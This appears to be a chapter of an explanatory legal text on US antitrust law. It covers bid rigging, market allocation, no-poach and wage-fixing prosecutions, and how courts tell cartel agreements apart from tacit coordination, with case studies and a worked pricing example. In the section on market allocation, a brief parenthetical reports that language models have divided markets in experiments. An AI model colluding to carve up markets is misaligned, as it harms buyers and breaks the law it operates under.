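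The Department also warned that if a losing bidder's reward is a subcontract or a supply order, the reward itself creates a vertical relationship, which on the Fourth Circuit's reasoning could protect both firms from prosecution. Bloomberg Law's *What’s a Little Bid-Rigging Among Friends?* raised the same objection, noting that bid riggers often disguise kickbacks as such deals. The objection may overstate the ruling. Contech and Pomona had done business for two decades before Brewbaker's scheme, and a judge could decide that an overpriced subcontract has none of the benefits of a dealer network, though the conspirators would start with a presumption in their favour.

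The Department preferred Taft's test for ancillary restraints, under which Brewbaker would have had to show that the supply relationship reasonably needed the agreement on bids. He would probably have struggled, because Contech could have avoided undercutting its dealer by deciding on its own not to bid, and its training material had warned him that it "cannot agree with the dealer to supply a higher bid". The backup bid is perhaps his best argument, but it does not explain why the State had to believe that the two bids were independent. The ancillary test seems better because it requires a defendant to connect the supply relationship to the rigged bid, not merely to show that the relationship exists.

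The Fourth Circuit refused to rehear the case in February 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to review it that November, according to the law firm Troutman's *Antitrust Burden Heightened in Fourth Circuit for Prosecutors in Hybrid Horizontal-Vertical Relationships* (2024). The Supreme Court's refusal left *Brewbaker* binding on federal trial judges in those five States, though it did not endorse the decision. The Department generally brings criminal charges under Section 1 only for per se violations, so it will struggle to bring them against a supplier and its dealer there. It can still charge fraud, and Brewbaker's fraud convictions survived because his certificates were false whichever antitrust test applied.

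The Department continues to oppose the Fourth Circuit's approach in cases outside that circuit. In February 2026 it argued in a Florida case that calling an agreement "hybrid" does not determine whether the per se rule applies (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026).

Fragrance makers made a similar argument in a New Jersey case that concerns price fixing rather than bids but raises the same question about rivals who supply each other. Companies that bought fragrance ingredients accused Firmenich, Givaudan, International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF) and Symrise of fixing prices, and IFF has settled some of the claims, according to the National Law Review. *Fragrance firms say hybrid relationships not per se unlawful* (Vickers, 2026) reported that fragrance companies asked the judge in July 2026 to rule for them, arguing that their "hybrid" relationships took them outside the per se rule.

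The fragrance makers had some support from the Third Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial judges in New Jersey. In a case about mushroom prices, that court had approved the rule of reason because the alleged conspiracy combined horizontal and vertical dealings among growers and distributors, according to Troutman. The Justice Department objected that distributors' participation should not excuse price fixing by competitors. In September 2026 it told the New Jersey judge that their motion raised "significant questions" about a Third Circuit ruling that the court had revised after the Department challenged its wording, according to Law360's *DOJ Eyes Per Se Rule In Fragrance Antitrust Suit*.

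In early November the judge refused to end the case and held that the per se rule applied to the alleged conspiracy despite the companies' supply relationships, as Law360's *Odor In The Court* reported. The Justice Department had closed its criminal investigation in February, according to Law360. Later in November the European Commission fined Firmenich, Givaudan and IFF a total of €471.9 million. Salvador (2026), in *EU fines fragrance suppliers €471.9 million over exchanges of pricing information*, reported that the three acknowledged sharing sensitive information, including about possible price increases for Unilever. Despite that admission, the buyers in the American case still have to prove that the companies agreed on prices.

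The two decisions may be compatible. Contech could at least claim to be protecting a dealer that sold its product, while buying ingredients from one another seems a weaker reason for several manufacturers to need to fix prices. But a judge who followed Richardson's reasoning literally would call both relationships hybrid and begin with the rule of reason. The New Jersey decision does not bind other courts, so for now the treatment of rivals that supply each other depends partly on which court hears the case.

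### High bids, joint bids and no bid at all

A company can legally bid high on purpose. Suppose paver C has all the work it can handle but wants to stay on the town's list of bidders. It can bid $1.30 million, expecting to lose, as long as it chooses that figure independently. The same bid is a crime if C submits it at A's request to help A win.

C may also decide not to bid because its crew is busy or because it expects A to win. Contech was also free to stop competing with its dealer, Pomona, for these contracts. But promising Pomona that it would not bid would have been bid suppression, which is an agreement not to bid.

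Two companies can also bid together if they have a real joint project. Suppose B has the asphalt plant for a large road and C has the crew, and neither could do the job alone. If they submit one bid in both names, the town gains a bidder and knows whom it is dealing with. In *McMullen v. Hoffman* (1899), the Supreme Court contrasted such open ventures with a secret deal between companies that had submitted separate bids. Disclosure may not be enough, however. If A and B could each easily do the job alone and bid together only to avoid competing, they would have difficulty showing that their joint bid was an ancillary restraint.

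Contractors often have to discuss prices before a bid, as Contech and Pomona did before 2009 when one needed a quote for metal and the other for labour. The judge at Brewbaker's trial told the jury that exchanging information about bid prices is not by itself illegal. Federal contracting rules are stricter and require a bidder to certify that it set its price independently, that it has not disclosed the price to a competitor and will not do so before the bids are opened, and that it has not tried to restrict competition by influencing whether a competitor bids. A paver that shows a rival its final price without agreeing on what either will bid has not violated Section 1 but may have signed a false certificate.

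## Market allocation, from territories to workers

In market allocation, competitors divide a whole market in advance by customer, territory, product or worker, and then none competes for another's share, whereas bid riggers divide work one contract at a time.

A draft jury instruction from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2022) gives the example of two companies selling auto parts in Denver. They break the law if they agree that one will serve only people who live north of Sixth Avenue and the other only people south of it. They also break it if they reserve Honda owners for one company, or if each promises not to sell to the other's past customers. These agreements are illegal even if a Denver driver could still buy parts in Colorado Springs, because the two companies have stopped competing with each other. They could also divide the market by product, with one giving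 up tyres and the other batteries. According to the Justice Department, some companies in such agreements quote the other's customers a deliberately high price instead of turning them away.

### What the buyer loses

If two gravel firms fix a price, a builder can still choose between them, so each has a reason to offer quicker delivery or cleaner stone. These improvements offset a little of the overcharge. If the firms instead split the county, with firm A taking the north and firm B the south, a builder in the north can buy only from A. A can then raise its price and also deliver late without losing the builder to B.

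Allocation is also easier to run. The firms never have to agree on a price, or revise it when diesel becomes more expensive, because each sets its own. Cheating is easier to spot as well: B's truck on a northern building site is more visible than a secret discount. (Language models have divided markets in experiments too.)

Allocation is sometimes less harmful than price fixing. If five other firms sell gravel throughout the county, A and B gain little by dividing the county between them, and a price agreement among all seven firms would cost builders far more.

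### The small grocers

In *United States v. Topco Associates, Inc.* (1972), the Supreme Court applied the per se rule to a division of territories that may have helped small firms compete with large ones. Topco was a buying cooperative owned by about 25 small and medium-sized supermarket chains in 33 states. Large chains such as A&P had private labels, brands that were sold only in their stores and that cost the chains less to buy and promote than national brands. Topco gave its members something similar by obtaining more than 1,000 products for them, most under brand names that it owned.

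Members could sell Topco brands only in the territories on their licences, nearly all of which were exclusive in practice. They also needed permission to sell the goods wholesale. To join, a chain needed the votes of 75 per cent of the members, or 85 per cent if the nearest member or any member within 100 miles objected. Members therefore had something close to a veto over local competition in Topco goods.

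The trial judge found that the territories limited competition in Topco brands, but that the members' greater ability to compete with other supermarkets far outweighed this. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the Supreme Court, held that the judge should not have made the comparison. He wrote that courts cannot meaningfully weigh lost competition in one part of the economy against increased competition in another, and that only Congress, not the grocers, could decide to trade one for the other.

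Some of the criticism came from within the Court. Justice Harry Blackmun voted with the majority only because he thought the per se rule too firmly established to oppose, and he predicted that the decision would make it easier for the "bigs" to "get bigger". Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented. He argued that Topco products did not exist until the members formed the cooperative, so the members had not divided an existing trade. He considered the territories ancillary to a lawful project. The trial judge had found that a chain needed annual sales of at least $250 million to run a competitive private-label programme alone. Topco's members averaged about $92 million each in 1967, on total sales of $2.3 billion. Their share of their local markets averaged about 6 per cent, so a shopper who disliked a member's prices could usually go elsewhere. Howard Shapiro, who argued the case for the government,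 was less confident than he appeared, according to *Rambling Through Economic Theory*, a chapter on the case.

The critics have a strong case for the cooperative but a weaker one for its territories. The sales figures show why small chains needed to buy together, but not why they had to keep Topco goods out of one another's areas. Topco replied that a brand is no longer a private label if a nearby competitor also sells it, and that members would leave without exclusive territories. But it also said that the lack of a licence had never stopped a member from building a store, and Marshall found the two claims hard to reconcile. Topco often reserved areas for members that did no business there, in case they later expanded. A judge who asked what the cooperative reasonably needed might have struck down those territories and upheld some of the others.

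### The bar exam course

The division of the country in *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990) is much harder to defend. BRG and Harcourt Brace Jovanovich (HBJ), the largest national provider of bar exam courses, competed in Georgia from 1977 to 1979. In 1980 HBJ agreed to leave Georgia to BRG and license its materials and brand name there, and BRG agreed to stay out of the rest of the country. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted that BRG immediately raised its price from $150 to more than $400. HBJ received $100 for each student plus 40 per cent of revenue over $350. On a $400 fee, HBJ would get $120 and BRG would keep $280, nearly twice its old price.

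The lower courts ruled for the companies because the two had not explicitly agreed on a price and had not split Georgia, the market where they had competed, since BRG got all of it. Under that reasoning, two gravel firms would break the law by dividing one county between them but not by each taking a whole county. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the distinction and held that competitors may not split a market they share or reserve separate markets for each other. It also took the revenue formula and the sudden price increase as signs that the companies had meant to raise the price.

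### Employers who agree about workers

Employers compete for workers as buyers of labour. In a wage-fixing agreement, employers agree not to compete on pay, benefits or other compensation. In a no-poach agreement, which the Justice Department counts as market allocation, they agree not to solicit, hire or otherwise compete for each other's employees.

Suppose both gravel firms employ drivers. If they agree to pay no more than $28 an hour, they have fixed a price as buyers of labor. If they promise not to hire each other's drivers, each can still set its own wage, but a driver can no longer get a raise by threatening to join the other firm. Many no-poach agreements forbid only recruiting, so a driver who hears about a job can still apply for it. Prosecutors have struggled to persuade courts that such agreements divide a market.

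The Justice Department's first criminal wage-fixing trial ended in April 2022. Neeraj Jindal, who owned a staffing company in Texas, was accused of conspiring to lower the pay of physical therapists who treated patients at home. The judge had already ruled that wage fixing is illegal per se, but the jury acquitted Jindal and a co-defendant, John Rodgers, of that charge. It convicted Jindal only of obstructing an FTC investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Health Care Staffing Executive Convicted of Obstructing FTC Investigation*. He received three years' probation, according to Law360's *USA v. Jindal*.

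The first no-poach trial, of the dialysis company DaVita and its former chief executive, Kent Thiry, ended the same month in Denver. Prosecutors alleged agreements with three companies run by former DaVita executives. As Salvatore (2022) reported in *Ex-DaVita CEO's 'Feelings' Drove No-Poach Crimes, DOJ Says*, these companies generally could not approach DaVita's employees, and an employee who applied anyway had to tell a DaVita boss before receiving an offer.

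Judge R. Brooke Jackson had ruled that a promise not to solicit another company's workers is illegal per se only if its purpose is to allocate a market. He told the jurors that they could not find such a conspiracy unless the agreements "sought to end meaningful competition for the services of the affected employees" (quoted in Jenner & Block, *DOJ Prosecutions in Employment Related Antitrust Suits Fall Flat*). Courts had long treated dividing customers as a crime, but this was among the first criminal cases about dividing workers, and he explained before the trial that he did not want to enlarge the per se category (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, *Order Resolving Disputes on Proposed Jury Instructions*, 2022). However, he rejected the defendants' stricter test, under which all competition had to stop.

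The instruction made conviction hard because it introduced a question of degree. Prosecutors normally need to prove only that the defendants agreed, since an agreement to add 1 per cent to a price is price fixing just as much as an agreement to add 20. Here they also had to prove how much competition the defendants meant to remove. DaVita's lawyer Jack Dodds built his closing argument on this, telling the jury that the government had to show an intent to end competition: "Not slowing it down. Not making it harder." The terms of the agreements helped him, since employees could still apply to the other companies and some did move.

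Because purpose was at issue, the defendants could also introduce evidence that the per se rule usually excludes. They could not argue that the agreements were justified, but they could show that employees who told their bosses they were leaving had received raises or promotions, as a sign that the agreements had some other aim. Prosecutors offered the analogy of a parent who robs a bank to feed starving children but has still planned a robbery. Jackson agreed that one unlawful purpose was enough and proposed telling the jury so. Jurors still had the difficult task of separating evidence of the agreements' purpose from evidence of their merits.

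The prosecutors had some evidence that the restrictions affected hiring. A recruiter testified that 80 to 90 per cent of executive recruiting happens through solicitation. Elliot Holder, a former DaVita analyst, said he gave up on a job at one of the companies in 2016 because it told him to notify his bosses and he feared losing both jobs. The jury acquitted DaVita and Thiry on all counts (Salvatore, 2022, *DaVita, Ex-CEO Acquitted In Antitrust No-Poach Trial*). Jurors do not have to explain a verdict, so the judge's instruction to them may not have been decisive.

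Jackson's test is hard to reconcile with the law on customers. In one case he cited, the judge told jurors that competitors allocate customers if, for example, they agree not to solicit each other's. *Lessons From the First Criminal No Poach Trial*, written by DaVita's trial lawyers for Bloomberg Law, defends treating workers differently by arguing that agreements affecting them can inherently benefit competition. An employer might spend more on training, for instance, if a partner promised not to hire the trainees. But that supports asking whether a real collaboration needs the promise, and courts already ask that about customers. Jackson's concern about novelty is more persuasive, at least in a criminal trial, where fair warning matters most.

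The judge decided *United States v. Patel* himself instead of leaving it to the jury. Prosecutors had charged Mahesh Patel of Pratt & Whitney, the aircraft-engine maker, and five executives of engineering suppliers with restricting the hiring of one another's engineers. Some of the emails looked damning. In one, Patel told a supplier not to hire a partner's employees even if the employees approached it first. He said this was the only way to prevent "poaching and price war".

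Judge Victor Bolden acquitted all six defendants in April 2023, after the prosecution had presented its case. In his *Ruling and Order on Defendants' Motions for Judgment of Acquittal* (U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, 2023), he assumed that they had agreed to restrict hiring but found too many exceptions for the agreement to allocate the market "to any meaningful extent". Pratt & Whitney could hire from QuEST, one of the suppliers, if QuEST consented, and it had hired 41 QuEST engineers in 14 months. The restrictions kept changing, and even the hiring freezes had exceptions. Nearly all the engineers who testified were by then working for a company they had applied to during the alleged conspiracy.

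The number of hires is good evidence that the engineers could move. QuEST lost 48 employees to Pratt & Whitney in 2015 and asked for a hiring freeze the next year. A rule allowing moves with the current employer's consent is weaker evidence, because an engineer whose employer can veto a new job does not benefit from competition between the two companies. Bolden relied on a binding appeals court decision about insurance agents, who could also transfer only with permission.

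A jury in Maine had also acquitted four home-care agency managers of no-poach and wage-fixing charges. By then, all four of the Justice Department's criminal labour-market trials had ended in acquittals on the antitrust charges, and only one other case had produced a guilty plea, according to JD Supra.

### The Las Vegas nurses

The Department won its first wage-fixing conviction in April 2025, against Eduardo Lopez, who ran home-nursing agencies in Las Vegas. In 2016 he managed one of three agencies that together had 90 per cent of the local market. That March, Nevada's Medicaid programme announced plans to pay agencies more for home care. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Answering Brief for the United States* (2026), the three local managers met for lunch eight days later and agreed to limit nurses' wages so that the agencies could keep the increase. One of the agencies, Maxim,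 stood to gain about $500,000 a year.

In September Lopez texted Dan Lubinsky, Maxim's local manager, that he was thinking of offering registered nurses $30 to $35 an hour. Lubinsky suggested $27 to $30, and Lopez replied, "Sounds like a deal." A nurse paid the bottom of Lubinsky's range instead of the bottom of Lopez's would earn $6,000 less over a 2,000-hour year.

Lopez later opened his own agency and promised to keep to the agreed rates. In May 2019 Lubinsky discovered that Lopez was paying up to $33 because he needed to hire quickly. Lubinsky considered the deal over and raised Maxim's pay range to $28–$32. Maxim's lawyers found out about the agreement within months, and the company reported it. Lubinsky then recorded conversations for the FBI, and Lopez admitted to an agent that the competitors had agreed to keep wages within a dollar of each other.

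The jury convicted Lopez of wage fixing, and of five counts of wire fraud for selling his agency without telling the buyer about the criminal investigation. In November 2025 the judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison and a $550,000 fine, and ordered him to pay about $2.5 million in restitution and forfeit nearly $10.5 million. Much of this punishment reflects the fraud, since the forfeited money came from the sale and the judge also used that gain to calculate the recommended sentence.

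Lopez appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which denied him bail during the appeal in March 2026 (Koenig, 2026, *9th Circ. Denies Bail Pending Nurse Wage-Fixing Appeal*). In its July brief, the Department notes that he does not dispute that the evidence was sufficient to convict him. He objects to how the trial was run and to his sentence, so the appeal is unlikely to change what counts as wage fixing.

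Wage fixing is easier to prosecute than no-poach agreements in one respect. An agreed pay range is an agreed price, so prosecutors don't have to show that it ended meaningful competition. This doesn't fully explain the Las Vegas verdict, since juries in Texas and Maine acquitted people of wage fixing. The Las Vegas jury also had a confession and text messages containing the pay figures.

### When the rival refuses

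All these cases depended on an agreement. If one company proposes to divide a market and the other refuses, neither has violated Section 1, which does not cover failed attempts. Prosecutors must bring another charge, such as mail fraud, wire fraud or attempted monopolisation under Section 2.

Prosecutors charged Nathan Zito of Billings, Montana, the paving company president in the highway crack-sealing case, with attempted monopolisation. Zito had approached his competitor about a "strategic partnership" as early as January 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Pleads Guilty to Criminal Attempted Monopolization*.

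Zito's guilty plea in 2022 gave the Department its first successful criminal prosecution for attempted monopolisation since the mid-twentieth century, according to the National Law Review. Prosecutors asked for six months to a year in prison, PYMNTS reported. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, including six months of home detention, and fined him $27,000, according to Construction Dive.

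To prove attempted monopolisation, prosecutors must show, beyond the invitation itself, that the defendant specifically intended to gain or keep monopoly power, the ability to control prices or exclude competitors, and that there was a "dangerous probability" of success. Zito helped prosecutors by saying on the recorded calls that the two companies were each other's only real competition. With his competitor gone from Montana and Wyoming, he would have had those markets almost to himself. If five companies, including his, had been sealing cracks there, persuading one to leave would still have left him with three rivals, and the charge would probably have failed.

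## Agreement, and how it differs from pricing alike

Suppose Nathan Zito's competitor had never answered his proposal and had then stopped bidding in Montana. A jury might conclude that the competitor had accepted the offer by its conduct, or that it had found the work there unprofitable. Montana would have lost a bidder in either case, but the two companies would have violated Section 1 only if the competitor had accepted the offer.

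Section 1 requires an agreement because the contracts, combinations and conspiracies it bans all take at least two parties. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly*, Souter (2007), writing for the Supreme Court, repeated the Court's earlier statement that the "crucial question" is whether the conduct came "from independent decision or from an agreement, tacit or express".

### What counts as agreeing

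Courts describe an agreement in several stock phrases. The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026) lists a "unity of purpose", a "common design and understanding", a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". The last is the most useful because "commitment" separates an agreement from mere awareness of a rival.

Firm A may be certain that firm B will match a new gravel price of $12 a tonne, because B has matched the last five increases. A can lawfully act on that forecast. An agreement also requires each firm to have given the other some assurance about what it will do. Souter quotes a commentator who looks for conduct that suggests "restricted freedom of action and sense of obligation".

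The difference often shows when one competitor stops matching the others. If B doesn't match A, then A has guessed wrong if it only made a forecast, but if the two had an agreement, A will think B has broken its word and may say so. When Dan Lubinsky learned in 2019 that Eduardo Lopez was paying nurses up to $33 an hour, he considered their deal over, which makes sense only if they had a deal.

The assurance does not have to be in words. If A remarks over lunch that it would hate to be the only firm charging $12 on Monday, B nods, and both charge $12 on Monday, a jury could find an agreement. Lawyers would call this a tacit agreement, which is illegal. Economists use "tacit collusion" for something legal, in which firms keep prices high because each foresees how the others would react, without giving each other any assurance. "Tacit coordination" is a less confusing name for the legal behavior.

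### How high prices last without a promise

In the gravel table, each firm earns $100,000 a month if both price high and $60,000 if both price low. A firm that undercuts the other earns $180,000, so in any single month undercutting is more profitable. But suppose that A and B, who have never spoken, both price high, and each privately intends to continue until the other cuts its price, and to price low from then on.

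A's best choice depends on how much it values later profits. Economists measure this with a discount factor, *d*, the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm puts on next month's profit compared with this month's. If *d* is 0.9, a profit of 100 next month is worth 90 now, and the same profit in two months is worth 81. Interest lowers *d* a little, and so does any chance that the rivalry will end, for example because a pit runs out.

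If A keeps its price high, it earns 100 every month, which is worth

100 + 100*d* + 100*d*² + … = 100 / (1 − *d*)

(To check the sum, call 1 + *d* + *d*² + … *S*. Multiplying *S* by *d* removes its first term, so *S* − *dS* = 1, and *S* = 1 / (1 − *d*).)

If A cuts its price, it earns 180 this month and 60 in every later month:

180 + 60*d* + 60*d*² + … = 180 + 60*d* / (1 − *d*)

Keeping the price high is at least as good as cutting it when

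100 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 180 + 60*d* / (1 − *d*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives

100 ≥ 180(1 − *d*) + 60*d* = 180 − 120*d*

so 120*d* ≥ 80, and therefore

*d* ≥ (180 − 100) / (180 − 60) = 2/3

The top of the fraction is the extra profit A makes in the month it cheats. The bottom is A's profit in that month minus its profit in a month when every firm charges low prices.

Two-thirds is not a demanding figure for firms that set prices monthly. With interest at 1 per cent a month and a 5 per cent chance each month that the market disappears, *d* is about 0.94. Keeping the price high is then worth roughly $1.67 million to A, and cutting it only about $1.12 million. A would have to be very impatient, or expect the market to vanish soon, before undercutting paid. At *d* = 0.5, for instance, cutting is worth $240,000 and holding $200,000. (Anything that lets rivals react faster also makes undercutting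 less attractive, which matters for pricing programs.)

The calculation involves no promise. Even A's threat to match a low price is credible without one, because once B prices low, A earns 60 by pricing low too and 20 by keeping its price high.

Two firms that start at the low price can also reach the high one without communicating. Suppose A raises its price first. It earns 20 that month instead of 60, but earns 40 more than before in every later month if B follows. B can match and earn 100 a month from then on, or earn 180 for one more month and then fall back to 60 when A lowers its price again. This is the same choice as in the formula, so B does better by matching if *d* is above two-thirds.

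The formula shows only that high prices can last. Low prices every month are just as stable, since neither firm gains by raising its price if it expects the other never to follow. Firms that don't talk may also misunderstand each other. A might see B's discount to one large builder as the start of a price war, when B was only clearing old stock. The Supreme Court wrote in 1993 that firms coordinating silently must rely on "uncertain and ambiguous signals". A phone call would clear up the misunderstanding, which is one reason executives still risk prison by talking when their firms could in theory coordinate without it.

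Silent coordination also becomes harder as the number of firms grows. Suppose five equal firms share the same county. Each earns 40 at the high price and 24 at the low one, and a firm that undercuts the others still takes 180. The threshold rises to (180 − 40) / (180 − 24), or about 0.90. With twenty firms it is about 0.98, so a firm whose *d* is 0.94 would undercut.

### What a plaintiff has to show

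Tacit coordination and a cartel can produce the same prices, so courts have had to decide how much evidence beyond matching prices a plaintiff needs. The Supreme Court has answered this for three stages of a lawsuit, and it addressed the last stage first.

In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp.* (1954), the owner of a suburban Baltimore cinema had asked the major distributors for newly released films, and each had refused, reserving them for cinemas downtown. The distributors said they had separate business reasons, chiefly that downtown cinemas drew larger audiences, and the jury sided with them. The owner argued that the judge should not have left the question to the jury, because such uniform refusals proved a conspiracy. The Court disagreed, holding that jurors may infer an agreement from parallel conduct but don't have to, and that the conduct is not an offence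 in itself. The law firm Faegre Drinker quotes the Court's remark that "conscious parallelism" had "not read conspiracy out of the Sherman Act entirely". The remark was needed because earlier decisions, such as a 1946 case against the big cigarette makers, had upheld findings of conspiracy without proof of a formal agreement.

*Matsushita Electric Industrial Co. v. Zenith Radio Corp.* (1986) concerned summary judgment, when a judge decides from both sides' evidence whether there is anything for a jury to resolve. American television makers accused Japanese rivals of conspiring for some twenty years to sell sets cheaply in the United States, drive the American companies out and then raise prices. The Supreme Court found the theory economically implausible, by five votes to four, because the conspirators would have accepted two decades of certain losses in the hope of a monopoly they still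 did not have. Competitors are also supposed to cut prices, so a jury's mistake would punish conduct the Sherman Act protects. The Court held that a plaintiff can reach a jury only with evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently, and that evidence equally consistent with conspiracy and independent action is not enough.

*Twombly* moved a version of this requirement to the start of a case, before the plaintiff can demand documents or question witnesses. Congress had opened local telephone service to competition in 1996 and required the regional monopolies to share their networks with newcomers. Subscribers alleged that the four remaining regional companies, which together controlled at least 90 per cent of the market, had all obstructed the newcomers and stayed out of one another's territories. The complaint quoted the chief executive of Qwest, one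 of the four, as saying that competing in another's territory might bring in quick money, "but that doesn't make it right".

The Court ordered the case dismissed. Each company had its own reasons to resist newcomers, and former monopolists might well stay in their own territories and expect their neighbours to do the same. Souter wrote that a complaint must contain enough facts to suggest that the defendants made an agreement, and that an account of parallel conduct alone "stays in neutral territory". The facts need not make an agreement probable, he added, so a judge may have to let a claim proceed even if she thinks it will probably fail. His practical reason for the rule was the cost of discovery, when each side obtains the other's documents and testimony. A defendant facing a bill for millions may settle even a groundless case.

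The best evidence of a secret agreement is in the defendants' files, which a plaintiff can't see until the complaint survives a motion to dismiss. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in *Twombly*, would have let the subscribers at least begin a supervised search. The majority indicated what might be enough without those files, noting that both sides accepted that a complaint could proceed if several competitors made complex and unprecedented changes to their pricing structure at the very same time for no other apparent reason. A firm can easily copy a rival's price, but it is much harder for four firms to arrive independently at the same new formula on the same day.

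### Plus factors, and why two of them are weak

Courts call the additional evidence "plus factors". The Third Circuit recognises at least three kinds: evidence of a motive to conspire, evidence that the defendants acted against their own interests, and evidence "implying a traditional conspiracy", such as signs that they met and exchanged assurances. In July 2026 the court applied these factors to Atlantic City casino-hotels that used the same pricing software.

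Motive proves little when sellers are few, because both gravel firms would rather earn 100 than 60 whether or not they have agreed. In an invented example, 100 two-firm markets have high, steady prices, and the firms have agreed in 30 of them. All 200 firms have a motive, so learning that a particular pair had one leaves the chance of an agreement at 30 per cent. The two owners made secret phone calls just before each price increase in 20 of the 30 markets with an agreement and in 7 of the other 70. Of the 27 markets with such calls, 20 have an agreement, or 74 per cent. The calls are useful evidence because they are much more common when firms have agreed.

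The Third Circuit defines acting against self-interest as conduct that would be irrational for a firm *in a competitive market*. A gravel firm that declines to undercut its only rival gives up 80 this month. That would be strange in a market with dozens of sellers, but in a market with two, the formula shows that it is the firm's best policy whenever *d* is at least two-thirds. In a 2004 case about flat glass, the Third Circuit said that pointing to motive and acts against self-interest largely restates the fact that the firms are interdependent.

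Both factors still have some value as evidence. Twenty sellers would struggle to keep prices high just by watching one another, so if they succeed, a judge has more reason to suspect that somebody organised them. And some conduct, such as telling a rival next month's secret prices and getting nothing in return, makes little sense even for a patient firm with only one rival. But where there are few sellers, a plaintiff usually needs the third kind of evidence.

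### Twenty cents a message

*In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* (Posner 2015), a decision of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, shows that a lot of suspicious evidence can still not be enough to prove an agreement. AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile sold about 90 per cent of American text messaging. Between 2005 and late 2008 they raised the price of a single message from as little as 2 cents, though more commonly 5, to 20 cents, while their costs were falling. The companies met through a trade association, and the complaint alleged that they had suddenly replaced varied, complicated pricing schemes with a uniform one and then raised prices by a third. In 2010 the court allowed the case to proceed on those allegations, which closely resemble the example that both sides had accepted in *Twombly*.

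After three years of discovery, customers had a September 2008 email that they considered a confession. In it, Adrian Hurditch, who worked on pricing at T-Mobile, told a colleague that the latest increase was "colusive [sic] and opportunistic". He also asked her to delete several emails. An AT&T executive had told the association's president that "we all try not to surprise each other" and that a company about to do something major tended to give the group "a heads up".

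The court nevertheless upheld summary judgment for the carriers. Posner pointed to an earlier email in which Hurditch acknowledged that the other carriers were raising prices but added "that doesn't mean we have to follow". If T-Mobile had promised to raise its price, it would have had to follow, or at least have been under great pressure to. Nothing suggested that Hurditch had ever communicated with anyone at a rival carrier. His request to delete the emails was as consistent with regret at insulting his bosses in writing as with a cover-up.

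The prices did not look much like a cartel's either. The four companies reached 20 cents in ten separate steps, and for most of the period T-Mobile charged 5 cents less than Sprint. It seems to have gained few customers as a result. Heavy users were moving to monthly bundles, and the people who still paid per text sent only a handful and hardly noticed the price. When Sprint went from 10 cents to 15 in 2006, it estimated that the average customer affected would pay 74 cents more a month. Few people change phone companies over that amount, so each carrier could expect to profit from an increase without any assurance from the others. Posner also doubted that they would risk prosecution to fix the price of a service that brought in a small and shrinking part of their revenue while still competing on bundles.

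The AT&T message is the hardest evidence to explain away. Posner answered that price increases had followed the meetings only after substantial delays, and that nobody knew what information the executives had exchanged. But a careful cartel might delay its increases to hide their connection to the meetings. Posner noticed a similar possibility when he discounted the carriers' internal studies, remarking that colluding firms would produce "independent" evaluations as a disguise. Under *Matsushita*, however, the customers had to do more than show that the evidence was compatible with a conspiracy, and Posner thought it was just as compatible with independent decisions.

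### Two rulings in September 2026

Two September 2026 decisions on whether a complaint was sufficient show how trial judges now apply these rules. The industries had similar structures, but the decisions reached opposite results.

Admixtures are chemicals builders add to concrete, cement and mortar to make them stronger and more stable. Buyers accused the largest producers of raising prices together from 2017. According to court papers cited by Stempel for Reuters, the defendants controlled an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of a $3 billion American market. The buyers also said production costs had been falling. Judge Lewis Liman in New York first dismissed the claims in June 2025 because, according to Mondaq's *Cement and Concrete Admixture Price Fixing Conspiracy Allegations Not Strong Enough*, the increases had differed in timing, region, product and amount. He found that the plus factors,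 including mergers and trade-association memberships, showed at most that a conspiracy was possible, not that it was plausible.

The buyers had also relied on investigations of the industry by competition authorities in several countries, which had included surprise searches of some companies' offices. Liman called this one of the "most superficially appealing allegations", according to Bloomberg Law's *Sika, Other Concrete Firms Get Federal Price-Fixing Suits Tossed* (2025), but an investigation shows only what an authority suspects. He let the buyers try again. Law360's *Concrete Giants Duck Price-Fixing MDL Again, For Good* reports that in September 2026 he dismissed the claims against the three dominant producers for good, because the buyers had still not adequately alleged a conspiracy or synchronised price increases in the United States.

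Two months earlier, the European Commission had formally accused several makers of construction chemicals of coordinating price increases in 2021 and 2022, as Willkie's *EU suspects building material companies and trade associations* (2026) reports. Those findings are preliminary. Even if confirmed, they would not by themselves prove an agreement about American prices, but they show why the buyers were suspicious.

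The other ruling concerned containerboard, the material used to make cardboard boxes. Artuso, a pastry company, alleged that the largest producers had coordinated a series of increases, beginning in 2020, that raised prices by more than 30 per cent. On September 4, Judge Mary Rowland in Chicago let the case proceed to discovery, according to *Artuso Pastry Foods Corp. v. Packaging Corporation of America, et al*, a page by Artuso's lawyers, Lowey Dannenberg. She found that "six lockstep or nearly lockstep price increases" were enough to show parallel conduct. The producers offered innocent explanations, including strong demand during the pandemic and the cost of recycled cardboard. The trade publication Packaging Dive reported that Rowland thought these factors did not track the increases closely enough to be an obvious explanation, and that she declined to choose between competing accounts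 before discovery.

The clearest difference between the two cases is that the box makers' prices moved together and the admixture makers' did not, or at least not demonstrably. Concentration can't explain the different outcomes, because Artuso alleged that five companies controlled at least 85 per cent of North American containerboard, about the same share as the admixture defendants had. Other courts also require parallel conduct. In April 2026 the Eighth Circuit rejected farmers' claims against makers of crop chemicals because the companies' actions were not alike enough in "substance, timing, or effect" to count as parallel, according to Bloomberg Law's *Syngenta, Corteva Freed From Farmer Crop-Input Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026).

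Rowland also found that the industry's consolidation made a conspiracy more plausible. Posner would have added that consolidation makes tacit coordination easier too. Rowland did not have to decide between the two explanations at this stage, but a later judge may. In an earlier containerboard case, buyers got past dismissal and through years of discovery. In 2017 another federal judge in Chicago ended their claims against the remaining defendants, holding that fifteen announced price increases and numerous supply cuts over six and a half years did not support a reasonable inference of conspiracy, as Wolters Kluwer's *Rejection of Containerboard Conspiracy Claims Shows Difficulty of Getting an Antitrust Case* recounts. The Seventh Circuit agreed the following year. To avoid the same result, Artuso will probably need evidence from the companies' files that those buyers did not find.

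### Should the law require an agreement at all?

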